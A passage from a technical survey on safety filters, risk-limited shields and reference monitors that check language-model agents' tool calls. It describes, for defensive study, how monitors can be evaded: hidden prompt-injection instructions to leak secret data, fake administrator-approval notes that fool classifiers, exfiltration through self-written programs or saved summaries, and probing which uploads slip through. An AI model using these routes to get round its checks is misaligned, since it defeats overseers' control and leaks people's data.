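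Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, avoid the network by simulating β from the current state at every step. They call β the "design policy" and distinguish it from the policy being filtered. Each simulation stops after some time T, so it can miss a later failure. The resulting function is still a valid barrier if the worst point of every path that looks safe comes before T, for example because β brings the system to rest in a safe place by then. On a simulated Segway, looking only five seconds ahead made the filter treat some states as safe even though it could not prevent a failure from them. Looking ten seconds ahead gave nearly the same result as thirty.

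They also simulate β under many randomly chosen disturbances and use the worst outcome. This protects against the disturbances in the sample, but a disturbance outside it could be worse. On a small quadcopter, a filter with 64 samples avoided a collision in all six flights of one test, while a filter that assumed a perfect model always collided. In a simulation of a small racing car, the crash rate was 0.80 for a planner without a barrier and 0.09 for one that used the sampled barrier. That is a large improvement, but it is still far from the theorem's guarantee of no failures.

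A change in the agent's behaviour can expose these errors, as it can expose an unsound abstraction, even though none of them directly involves the agent's policy. If a network underestimates the danger in some region of the state space, the filter can work perfectly until the agent starts going there. Verification therefore has to cover every state in the protected set and every action the filter might let through.

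### Keeping the fallback fixed and available

The fallback policy must not change with the agent's context. If the intervention is to tell a language-model agent to stop and undo its last step, the agent's response depends on π(a | s, H), where H is its history at that moment. Testing the intervention with one history would not establish what the agent does with another. A frozen network could supply the fallback if engineers always ran a separate copy with the same fixed context H₀, because π(a | s, H₀) does not change as the agent's own history grows. They would still have to prove that this policy is safe from the states where it takes over.

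A fallback policy can be learned, provided something reliable checks it. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that treat a learned fallback as untrusted. Before each action, the filter computes all the states the fallback could lead to under the permitted disturbances. It allows the action only if none of those states is a failure and the system always ends in a known safe set. The fallback can also be replaced while the system is running, as in a predictive filter, which makes a new plan at every step. The filter must keep the last plan that passed the check until another one passes.

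The machine must also be able to carry out the fallback. It can't brake if the brakes have failed or the agent has disconnected them, and landing requires enough battery charge. As with a shield, the model must include anything the agent can do to affect this, such as using up the charge needed for landing. Disturbances must also stay within the set D. Some filters narrow D when confidence is high in a prediction of how nearby people will move. This gives the robot more freedom, but the filter can usually no longer guarantee safety for all time.

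### What filtering costs the task

Hsu and colleagues prove that an ideal filter does not reduce the best performance an agent can achieve among policies that satisfy the same safety requirement. A policy that keeps the system safe under all permitted disturbances never takes an action that could lead out of the winning region, since failure might then be unavoidable. The ideal filter overrides only those actions, so it leaves every safe policy unchanged, including the best one. By this standard, the delivery drone that had to fly around the buildings lost no performance, because the shortcut was not safe.

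The result applies only to the least restrictive filter, which is too hard to compute for most practical systems. A filter that protects a smaller set can block the best safe policy. The result also concerns the best policy that exists, which may not be the one the agent has. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind the middle of a wide wall, and its controller always steers straight at the goal, which would work from any starting point in an open space. The filter removes the part of each movement that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. It stops there because its entire movement now points into the wall. A policy that went around the wall would reach the goal without the filter intervening.

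The controller in this example has lost a form of stability, meaning that a system settles at a chosen state and returns to it after small disturbances. A proof that the controller is stable assumes that the machine executes its commands, which is no longer true once a filter changes them. Hsu and colleagues note that neither safety nor stability implies the other. They also warn that a filter can make a machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set if the guarded policy keeps issuing commands that would take the machine outside it. An agent that has learned within its context to push against a limit could cause this jerking even if it never did so in testing.

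A filter's intervention rule affects how rough its corrections are. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compare several rules that in theory give the same guarantee, using a simulated rocket that has to reach a landing pad. Switching to the fallback at the last moment made the thrusters jump to full power. Choosing the acceptable action closest to the original command was smoother, and gradually tightening the limits before the last moment could reduce the total penalty further.

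### Keeping a goal within reach

The rocket's filter is supposed to prevent accidents and also bring the rocket to the pad. Blocking every action that would put the goal out of reach isn't enough to ensure arrival, because a robot that waited at Back for ever would never trigger such a filter. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a system with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent chooses the next state directly and has to reach state 1 eventually. Choosing 0 again never puts the goal out of reach, so the filter would let the agent keep choosing it for ever.

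A deadline solves the problem. Borquez and colleagues prove that a system will reach its goal by the deadline if it starts in a state from which it can do so and every action keeps that possible. The set of acceptable states shrinks as time runs out, until only the goal is left. In their simulations, most of the filters brought the rocket very close to the pad but left it slightly outside, which the researchers attribute to the simulation's time steps delaying some of the corrections.

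The same approach works for tasks with several parts. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* adds a timer to the state and uses the history of states to determine which parts of the task remain. In an experiment with a small drone, a safety-only filter kept the drone safe but let it violate its task specification. A filter for the whole specification ensured that the drone met it.

For the robot at the ledge, "visit Edge eventually" depends on the robot's policy, but "visit Edge within ten steps" doesn't have to. If the robot starts at Back, the filter can let it wait nine times. On the tenth step the filter blocks waiting, so the robot has to approach.

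## Shields that permit a small risk

In the ledge example, a shield that permits no risk would keep the robot away from Edge if retreating had any chance of making it slip. If the ground at Back could also give way, the winning region would be empty. Many real machines are in this position, because sensors and motors occasionally fail and other traffic can behave erratically. For these cases, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields that calculate the probability of failure and permit an action if that probability is low enough.

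Allowing a small risk can make an agent much more useful. The article's delivery drone had a 5 per cent chance in each grid cell of being blown off course. When its shield allowed no risk, it flew all the way round the buildings. With risk limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between them, slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these limits than with no shield or a zero-risk shield.

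### The failure probability of one action

The calculation needs a model that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. Let m(s, h) be the lowest probability of failing within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. In a failure state, m is 1. In every other state, m(s, 0) = 0, and for longer horizons

m(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all next states. The risk of a particular action is

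risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1).

This is the probability that the agent fails within h steps if it takes action a now and then behaves as safely as possible. The horizon h is usually finite because even a tiny unavoidable risk that recurs forever eventually leads to failure with probability 1. Engineers can set h to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

Neither formula includes the agent's policy, so the risk of an action is the same for a careful agent and a reckless one, and it stays the same when context changes an agent's behaviour.

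Suppose the robot at the ledge has a third action at Edge, called "lean", which makes it fall with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it at Edge. Since the robot can always retreat afterwards, leaning has a risk of 0.01, compared with 0 for retreating and 0.5 for probing. A shield with a limit of 0.01 permits retreating and leaning but blocks probing.

### Fixed and relative limits

An absolute threshold λ permits an action if its risk is at most λ. In some states every action may exceed the threshold, and the shield then has to fall back on the safest one available. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one instead. In Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield permits action a if

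δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options.

Either kind of threshold can be stricter than the other. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.8, if the two safest actions in a dangerous state have risks of 0.20 and 0.25, the absolute shield allows only the first, while the relative shield allows both. In a safer state where the risks are 0.001 and 0.009, the same thresholds lead the absolute shield to allow both actions and the relative shield to block the second. If a completely safe action exists, this relative shield blocks all risky actions for any δ above zero. Heck and colleagues found that it then behaved exactly like a zero-risk shield in their tests.

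### Calculating the risk while the agent is moving

Calculating the risk of every action in every state in advance can take too long. Könighofer and colleagues have the shield calculate risks at run time instead, in settings where the agent makes decisions only occasionally. They test this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake can choose its direction only at crossings. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield models what could happen up to h steps beyond the next crossing, including the other snake's possible moves and their probabilities. It then calculates the risk of each corridor the snake could take, and can update these figures if the other snake makes a choice in the meantime.

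In 200 measured calculations for each setting, the shield never took more than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. For 20 steps, it took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. By comparison, calculating a shield in advance for a similar game took about six hours with a horizon of only ten steps. The method gives no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield hasn't finished.

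With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent with a shield never lost a training game through a collision. It later won 96 of 100 games, against 54 for an agent trained without the shield. A more aggressive agent, which tried to cut off its opponent, was also trained with a shield. It then won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on and 698 with it off, while an agent trained and run without a shield won 870. This supports the conclusion of Alshiekh and colleagues that a shield has to stay on after training.

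### How permitted risks add up

The risk of an action assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but a shield with a threshold does not make it do so. At the next step, the agent may take another action at the limit. If the robot at the ledge leans 100 times, it falls with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The shield permits a robot to retreat or to lean, and each single lean meets the limit of 0.01. A robot that always retreats never falls. If it retreats early in its context and later learns to lean, its chance of falling can rise from zero to 63 per cent without the shield blocking any action. The total risk therefore depends on the robot's policy, even though the same limit on each action applies under every policy.

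*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deliberately accepts this weakness. In its example, the probability of failure within four steps should be at most 0.1. Any policy that takes a certain risky action at most once meets this limit. The shield still permits the action at every step, because the agent could always behave safely from then on. The article rejects a stricter shield that would block the action after its first use, because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict an agent for past risks that did no harm.

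The size of the gap depends on the agent. Heck and colleagues tested a variant of the threshold shield that allows a fixed margin of risk above the safest action, on a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. A greedy agent failed with probability 0.479, a random one with 0.131 and a timid one with 0.063. Each failed as often as it did without a shield, whether the limit was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2. The three agents were separate policies, but a single agent could move from timid to greedy behaviour as its context grew.

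Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculates risk in the same way. In its slippery-cliff experiment, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into lava, and on slippery tiles it slides north or south with probability 0.1. The researchers trained agents with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged the results over five runs each. The shielded agents stayed away from the lava, earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The limits allow a few falls because they apply to each decision, not to a whole run or to all of training.

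The toolkit's second experiment sets the limit to zero. An agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent, which in the model makes the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, whereas the unshielded agent was caught more and more often. With a limit of zero, no risk accumulates, so the guarantee covers the whole run and every policy, as with the water tank shield.

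### A budget for the whole run

To limit total risk without forbidding risk altogether, a shield can keep account of how much the agent has already used. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a risk budget q to the state. A run starts with q = p, the total failure probability that the engineers are willing to accept. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also divides its budget by naming a new budget q′(s′) for each possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

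1. The expected new budget is no larger than the current one: Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q.
2. The budget in each next state is at least the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there, with no limit on time. A failure state therefore needs a budget of 1.

The agent always has a permitted choice, because it can take the safest action and give each next state the minimum budget.

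A bound on total risk follows in a few lines. Let Qₙ be the budget after n steps, and let it stay at 1 once the system has failed. By the first condition, the budget never rises in expectation, whatever has happened so far, so E[Qₙ] ≤ p for every n. If the system has failed by step n, then Qₙ = 1, and otherwise Qₙ is at least 0. The probability of having failed by step n therefore cannot exceed the average of Qₙ:

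P(failure by step n) ≤ E[Qₙ] ≤ p.

Since this holds for every n, the probability of ever failing is at most p. This bound holds whichever permitted actions the agent chooses, even if its behaviour changes during the run.

The 2025 theorem covers only policies that depend on just the current state and budget, which would exclude an in-context learner. The argument above holds without that restriction, provided the model's probabilities remain correct given everything the agent knows. If the robot's context revealed when the next slip would happen, the robot could lean at that moment and be certain to fall. A shield based only on the worst case avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on probabilities.

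Suppose the robot at the ledge starts with a budget of 0.05. If it leans, the shield must reserve a budget of 1 for the 1 per cent chance of a fall, which leaves at most

q′ = (q − 0.01) / 0.99

if it stays at Edge. The budget falls from 0.05 to about 0.040, 0.031, 0.021, 0.011 and 0.001. After five leans it no longer covers another, and the robot's total chance of having fallen is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. A cautious robot never uses the budget, while one that learns to lean soon exhausts it and must then behave safely.

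The bound covers one run, so engineers have to decide when a run ends. If they reset the robot's risk budget to 0.01 at the start of each episode, its chance of falling at some point in 100 episodes can again reach 63 per cent. This matters for in-context learners, whose context often spans many episodes. A budget can cover the whole deployment only if it is not reset between episodes.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05 per episode, in environments that included several small grids and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed within their limits during and after training. In the grids, they reached almost the maximum reward, though they learned more slowly where the direct route led past lava.

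### Branches that the agent never visits

A zero-risk shield can leave every safe policy alone, but Heck and colleagues prove that a shield with a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 cannot always do so. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and its total probability of failure may be at most 0.5. Each room has a safe action and an action that always leads to failure. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. When the agent is in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. A shield that permits the fatal action in both rooms is therefore unsafe, and a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

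The risk budget avoids this problem by requiring the agent to commit to a division of the budget before the random outcome is known. To take the risk in the first room, the agent assigns that room a budget of 1 and the other a budget of 0. If an agent cannot divide a budget, such as a frozen network trained without one, someone else has to set the division. The bound still holds, but the shield may block choices that a different division would have allowed.

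Heck and colleagues instead use a shield that learns which risks are worth permitting. At first it permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds each choice the agent proposed to the permitted set if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still meets the risk limit. On the battery device with a limit of 0.05, this shield reduced the greedy agent's failure probability from 0.479 to an estimated 0.047. It permitted 84 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for the zero-risk shield.

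The agent's past behaviour affects which choices this shield permits, but not its safety guarantee, because each check covers every policy the shield would permit. If the agent's behaviour changes, the shield may have to block choices the agent now prefers, even if they would have been acceptable on their own, because choices added earlier can use up the permitted risk. However, the researchers prove that adding choices during an episode can allow an unsafe policy, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

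### When the probabilities are uncertain

These guarantees need correct probabilities, which is a stronger requirement than a complete list of possible next states. If the robot's true chance of falling each time it leans is 0.02 but the model uses 0.01, the budget of 0.05 permits five leans, and their total risk is about 0.096.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a set of plausible ones and applies the budget condition to the worst of them. If the chance of a fall lies between 0.005 and 0.02, the shield uses 0.02 and permits two leans instead of five. The sets come from sampled transitions and contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, so the limit on total failure holds with the same confidence. The paper defines policies as functions of the full history of states and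 actions, which covers agents whose behaviour changes during a run. In its experiments, shields built from single best estimates could violate the limit. The robust shields stayed within it, and agents earned more reward under them as the number of samples grew.

Other recent methods don't need a full model of the environment, but they rely on learned estimates of risk. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of its learned safety critic, and its theory concentrates on environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether an option, a routine that lasts several steps, will finish safely. They report that training in a simulated city was considerably safer with this method than with a shield that looks one step ahead. In both methods, an error in the critic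 can let through an action that an exact calculation would have blocked.

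## Permission checks on agents that call tools

Shields and safety filters need a model of how the environment responds to each action, and nobody has a full one for a language-model agent that works with files, websites and other people's inboxes. But such an agent acts by calling software tools, for example to read a file or send an email. A program between the agent and its tools can check every call before it runs. Security engineers call this program a reference monitor. The idea goes back to J. P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. The standard requirements are that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every access goes through it, and that people can review how it works.

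### From proposed call to decision

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the monitor's work as a cycle. The monitor keeps a record s of everything its rules depend on. When the agent proposes a call t, the monitor

1. suspends the call,
2. projects the record that would result, s′ = Δ(s, t), from a description of what each tool does,
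3. tests s′ against the rules, and
4. either commits, so that the call runs and s′ becomes the new record, or blocks the call, keeps s and tells the agent why.

Suppose a company lets an agent read files and send email under one rule: once the agent reads a file from the confidential folder, it may not send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has read such a file.

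| Proposed call | Confidential read so far? | Projected record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| email the price list to a customer | no | external message, no earlier confidential read | commit |
| read the merger plan in the confidential folder | no | confidential read | commit |
| email a colleague | yes | confidential read, internal message | commit |
| email the price list to a customer | yes | external message after a confidential read | block |

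The monitor commits the first email to the customer and blocks the last one, although the two calls are identical.

This rule is crude, because the price list contains nothing from the merger plan. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches sensitivity labels to individual files instead. In its example, the monitor lets an agent upload a status report to an outside website, but denies the same command after the agent copies a sensitive inventory over the report. The label follows the data through any number of temporary files, and the agent can still send out unrelated public files. If the agent reads sensitive content into its context, the monitor marks everything the agent writes afterwards as sensitive, because it can't determine what the agent has used.

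### Replacing the agent behind the monitor

The monitor guarantees that no external message follows a read of the confidential folder within a session. Once the first such read is in the record, the monitor blocks every later external message in that session, whatever policy proposed it. The guarantee is therefore policy-independent, like that of a zero-risk shield.

Ray (2026) proves more generally in *What Can Be Enforced?* that if a monitor can recognise violations of a safety rule from the record, it can enforce the rule against every stream of proposals, even one in which each proposal depends on everything executed so far. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a similar theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* for agents that test a client's computers for weaknesses, including agents that attackers have hijacked and agents that only pretend to be aligned.

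Experiments with different models behind the same rules fit these theorems. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces rules about order, such as identifying a customer before opening that customer's records. If a proposed call breaks a rule, the system has the model generate another, until one complies or the system reaches its retry limit. Without a guardrail, average compliance was about 38 per cent for models with public weights and 81 per cent for closed ones. With the system, it was 100 per cent for both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, 75.2 per cent instead of 71.8.

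### What the monitor has to observe

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for the guarantee of its monitor, FORGE. FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it uses must correctly describe what has happened. FORGE records which events could have influenced which others, so a rule can block an email that depends on a sensitive file through a long chain of messages. In one test, a document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret data to an outside address. An agent with only a written warning against leaks sent the data in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent never sent the data and still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

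A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs to redirect an agent from its task. FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the remaining successes were calls that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted. The others involved the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this setup.

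To have correct facts, a permission check needs a record that the agent can't write to. If a rule requires a verified customer, the agent must not be able to satisfy it by stating that the customer is verified. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore relies on a snapshot of the company's database and a journal of earlier events, and does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence.

A change in the agent's behaviour can expose a gap in what the monitor observes. Early in its context, an agent may open files only with the file-reading tool. Later it may learn to write a short program that opens a file and sends the contents to a website. *Kairos* (2026) points out the limitation of checking only the tool calls an agent declares. A monitor with this limitation would record one seemingly harmless call to run a program. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because its condition isn't met.

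Sistla and colleagues close much of this gap by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding back its network traffic. They watch the program's requests to the operating system, and if it reads one file and then writes another, they assume information has passed from the first to the second. They tested the method on 344 recorded attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two benchmarks. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on the other. Its scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of information, and actions it cannot trace in detail, such as database queries, which it can only block wholesale.

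*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) requires a new session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, including what is no longer visible in its context. The folder rule should define a new session the same way for confidential content. Otherwise, if the agent saves a summary of the merger plan on Monday and the monitor starts Tuesday with an empty record, the agent can load the summary and email it to a customer without breaking the rule as written. For an agent that learns across many episodes, the monitor's record has to last as long as the agent's memory.

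### Rules without look-ahead

The monitor projects how a call will change the record, but not what the rest of the world will do next. This is enough for many rules. Ray points out that blocking a call has no outside effect, so it can't violate a rule that only forbids certain effects. An agent under the folder rule can always comply by sending nothing, and the monitor never has to plan ahead to keep that option open.

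Dead ends appear when a rule can be broken without any action by the agent. Suppose an agent manages an account with a balance of 100, a standing order will take out 80 tonight, and the balance must never fall below zero. The agent proposes a transfer of 50. The projected balance is 50, so the monitor commits the transfer. Tonight the standing order will take the balance to −30, and if no money can come in before then, no later decision by the monitor can prevent this. A shield computed by solving a game would have blocked the transfer if its model included the standing order.

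Here the monitor gives a weaker guarantee, that no call by the agent will itself take the balance below zero, whatever the agent's policy. Whether the account stays in credit does depend on that policy. An agent that has always kept a reserve may stop doing so when its context changes, and all its transfers can still pass the check.

Rules that require something to happen cause a similar problem. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that allows a payment cannot undo it if the confirmation never comes, while one that blocks the payment interferes with an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Ray proves that no monitor of this kind can enforce the rule without interfering with compliant agents.

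### Rules that depend on a classifier

The folder rule uses a file's location, which a computer can look up. But people also put confidential text in other places. A rule about the text itself needs a judgement about whether the text is confidential, usually from a trained classifier, and a formal proof does not make that judgement correct. *Agenra* (2026), for example, describes a monitor with a formally verified core that checks whether an approval exists but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

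The simplest approach turns each classifier score into a yes or a no. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this loses information. Suppose an agent wants to send a summary of two messages to an outside service, and a classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first contains company secrets and a 0.25 probability that the second does. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both messages as harmless. Yet the probability that at least one contains secrets is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

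The method keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk consistent with them. In the main example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The agent runs A through a redaction tool, which fails with probability 0.1, joins the result to B and tries to send the combined file to a supplier. That file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction failed.

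- If all three events are independent, the redacted part is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.
- In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, so the redacted part is sensitive with probability 0.1. If this never coincides with B being sensitive, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

A monitor that blocks at a risk of 30 per cent would let the file through under the independence assumption and block it under the worst-case calculation.

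The method assumes nothing about how errors are related across steps unless the engineer supplies an assumption. This matters because tools tend to repeat their mistakes. If a redaction tool with failure probability p misses a name, it will probably miss it again when rerun on the same file. The chance that both runs fail is then close to p, whereas treating the runs as independent would give p².

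In general, the exact calculation looks for the joint distribution μ that maximises

R\* = Σ μ(x), summed over all combinations x in which the outgoing file is sensitive,

among all distributions that match the known probabilities and the tools' effects. With n uncertain or derived facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, which soon becomes too many. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Every real distribution produces a valid set of these numbers, but some valid sets belong to no real distribution. The maximum over the larger collection can't be below R\*, so the approximation may block too much but never understates the risk.

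### How well the bounds worked

The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from another benchmark, ATBench. They set risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and counted a run as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit. The following shares of violations were blocked on Intercode:

| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
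|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Independence, with the highest plausible probabilities | 96% | 83% | 94% |
| Independence, with probabilities drawn from the plausible range | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| A yes-or-no cut-off for each fact | 72% | 70% | 94% |

Much of the worst-case method's apparent lead over the independence assumption disappears when both use the highest plausible probabilities. On both benchmarks, at least 98 per cent of the runs that the worst-case method blocked were violations by the same definition. The worst-case method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, while an earlier method that also gives safe upper bounds took 1 second on Intercode and 7 seconds on ATBench.

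These results show that the approximation agrees with the exact calculation, but not that it stops leaks. The classifier scores and redaction failure rates were random numbers, and the researchers left out runs too complex for the exact calculation. They also warn that the bound can rise towards 1 over a long run. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1 per cent chance of being sensitive, and nothing is known about how these chances are related, the worst-case risk is 100 per cent. An agent in a long session could end up unable to send anything.

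### Error rates measured on earlier behaviour

The bound's accuracy depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest running each tool on a representative set of examples, counting its failures and calculating an upper confidence limit on its failure rate. With no failures in 100 trials, the 95 per cent limit is about 3 per cent. The guarantee can depend on the agent's policy here, because the agent's behaviour determines which examples are representative.

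Suppose a classifier misses 2 per cent of confidential passages that the agent copies word for word and 30 per cent of those it paraphrases. While the agent paraphrases 5 per cent of the time, the overall miss rate is 3.4 per cent. If it later paraphrases 80 per cent of the time, the miss rate rises to 24.4 per cent, although the classifier has not changed. The worst-case calculation does not correct for this, because it allows for any relationship between errors but takes each error rate as given.

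Ray tested whether 11 classifiers missed more violations when the text they judged included a short note claiming an administrator's approval. The requested actions stayed the same, but for 8 of the 11, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. An agent could learn within its context that such notes get its calls approved.

Like a shield's corrections, the monitor's refusals enter the agent's context and can change its behaviour. Ray ran an agent on 389 attacked tasks with and without a classifier that could block its calls. In 29 cases the attack succeeded only without the classifier, and in 22 it succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that tests without the monitor cannot, in general, establish how safe the agent will be with it. (A later section takes up the calibration of alarms under changed inputs.)

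Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence the error rates, either because the classifier receives only trusted inputs or because it withstands the changes an attacker could make. If the agent's behaviour can shift, we must also assume that the agent cannot influence them. Classifying files before the agent touches them and then tracking the labels comes closer to meeting this assumption, because the agent's wording no longer matters, although its choice of files still does. If the classifier wrongly clears 10 of 1,000 confidential files, an agent that picks files at random will seldom send one of the ten, but an agent that tries them all and remembers which uploads succeeded can send every one.

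## How past behaviour gets into a shield through its model

A shield's guarantee depends on a sound abstraction. With R(s, a) for the states that can really follow action a in state s, T(s, a) for those the abstraction lists, and the other premises in place, it has the form

for every policy: if R(s, a) ⊆ T(s, a) for all s and a, the system never fails.

The proof of a shield's guarantee relies on assumptions about the environment, not about the agent's policy. But engineers' evidence for these assumptions is often a record of what happened while an agent was running, which covers only the states the agent visited and the actions it took there. When the agent's behaviour changes, the shield may have to rely on parts of its model for which there is no evidence.

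### Accurate on average, or sound for every action

Suppose the robot at the ledge falls with probability 0.2 each time it leans over, and nobody knows this. The engineers have a log of 1,000 actions at Edge, with 995 retreats, five leans and no falls. The absence of falls would not be unusual, because the probability of five leans without a fall is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

If the engineers use the observed frequencies as probabilities, their model gives leaning a risk of zero, when the true risk is 0.2. Leans make up only 0.5 per cent of the log, so the model's average error over the logged actions is 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. Once the robot has learned to lean on 80 per cent of its visits, the average error is 0.16, although neither the model nor the ledge has changed. The agent's policy determines how much each action counts in this average, so an error that was low on past data can rise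 when the behaviour changes.

The engineers could instead calculate, for each action, the highest risk compatible with the log. With 95 per cent confidence for each action, the risk of retreating is at most about 0.003, but the risk of leaning could be as high as 0.45. A shield that uses these limits and allows risks of up to 0.05 permits retreating and blocks leaning. It would permit leaning only after 59 leans without a fall. The robot's past behaviour still affects this shield, because it determines which actions are blocked for lack of data. But if the true risks lie below the upper limits, the bound on each permitted action's risk holds however often the robot chooses that action.

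Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use sets of probabilities in this way in their robust shields. To fill in the sets, they sampled every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times, so no agent's habits affected the coverage. With few samples, the sets were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level.

A shield that permits no risk needs a complete list of successors, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. A common remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.1, then 29 retreats that all end at Back rule out a slip with 95 per cent confidence. If it is one in a million, the engineers need about three million retreats for the same confidence. The minimum has to come from knowledge of the machine, because the engineers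 can't infer it from the log.

Filters that work from camera images face the same problem in a much larger state space. They calculate safety from the predictions of a learned world model, a network that predicts how the robot's situation will develop. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats a prediction as a failure if the network is too uncertain about it, which keeps the robot near situations that the training data cover. The paper doesn't formally guarantee that failures will never happen. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in the world model can carry over into the safety values. Its filter compares predictions with later observations and becomes more cautious when they disagree, so it can't respond in advance to an error in a situation the robot has never encountered.

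### Learning the automaton while the agent runs

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build the whole abstraction from the agent's own record. Their method, dynamic shielding, repeats four steps:

1. Record the sequences of actions by the agent and the environment, with their outcomes.
2. Arrange the sequences in a tree, in which each state stands for one recorded history.
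3. Merge states that seem to behave alike, which turns the tree into a smaller automaton.
4. Combine the automaton with the safety specification, solve the game and install the resulting shield.

Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions before the agent has tried them. If the automaton treats two ledges as the same state, then after an action causes a fall at one, the shield blocks that action at the other. The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two states unless the record contains evidence against it. Early on there is little evidence, so the algorithm merges states that differ, and the shield then blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the record contains a long enough sequence that occurs from both states.

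The researchers also had to decide how the shield should treat actions the agent has never tried. In the usual game, an action with no recorded successor offers no way to stay safe, so the shield would block it. To let the agent explore, they changed the game so that unrecorded transitions lead to an extra state that counts as safe.

If the early robot's record contains forty retreats from Edge and no probes, a dynamic shield permits probing. The later robot then falls with probability 0.5 on its first probe, and the shield starts to block probing only after the record contains a fall. A shield that blocked all untried actions would prevent the fall, but it would also permanently restrict the robot to actions it had already tried. In both cases, the early policy affects what the shield lets the later robot do.

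### What dynamic shielding proves

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the system safe if the learned automaton is a sound abstraction and correctly predicts the outcome of every possible sequence. RPNI is certain to learn such an automaton if the record includes a "characteristic set", a collection of sequences rich enough to distinguish the system's states.

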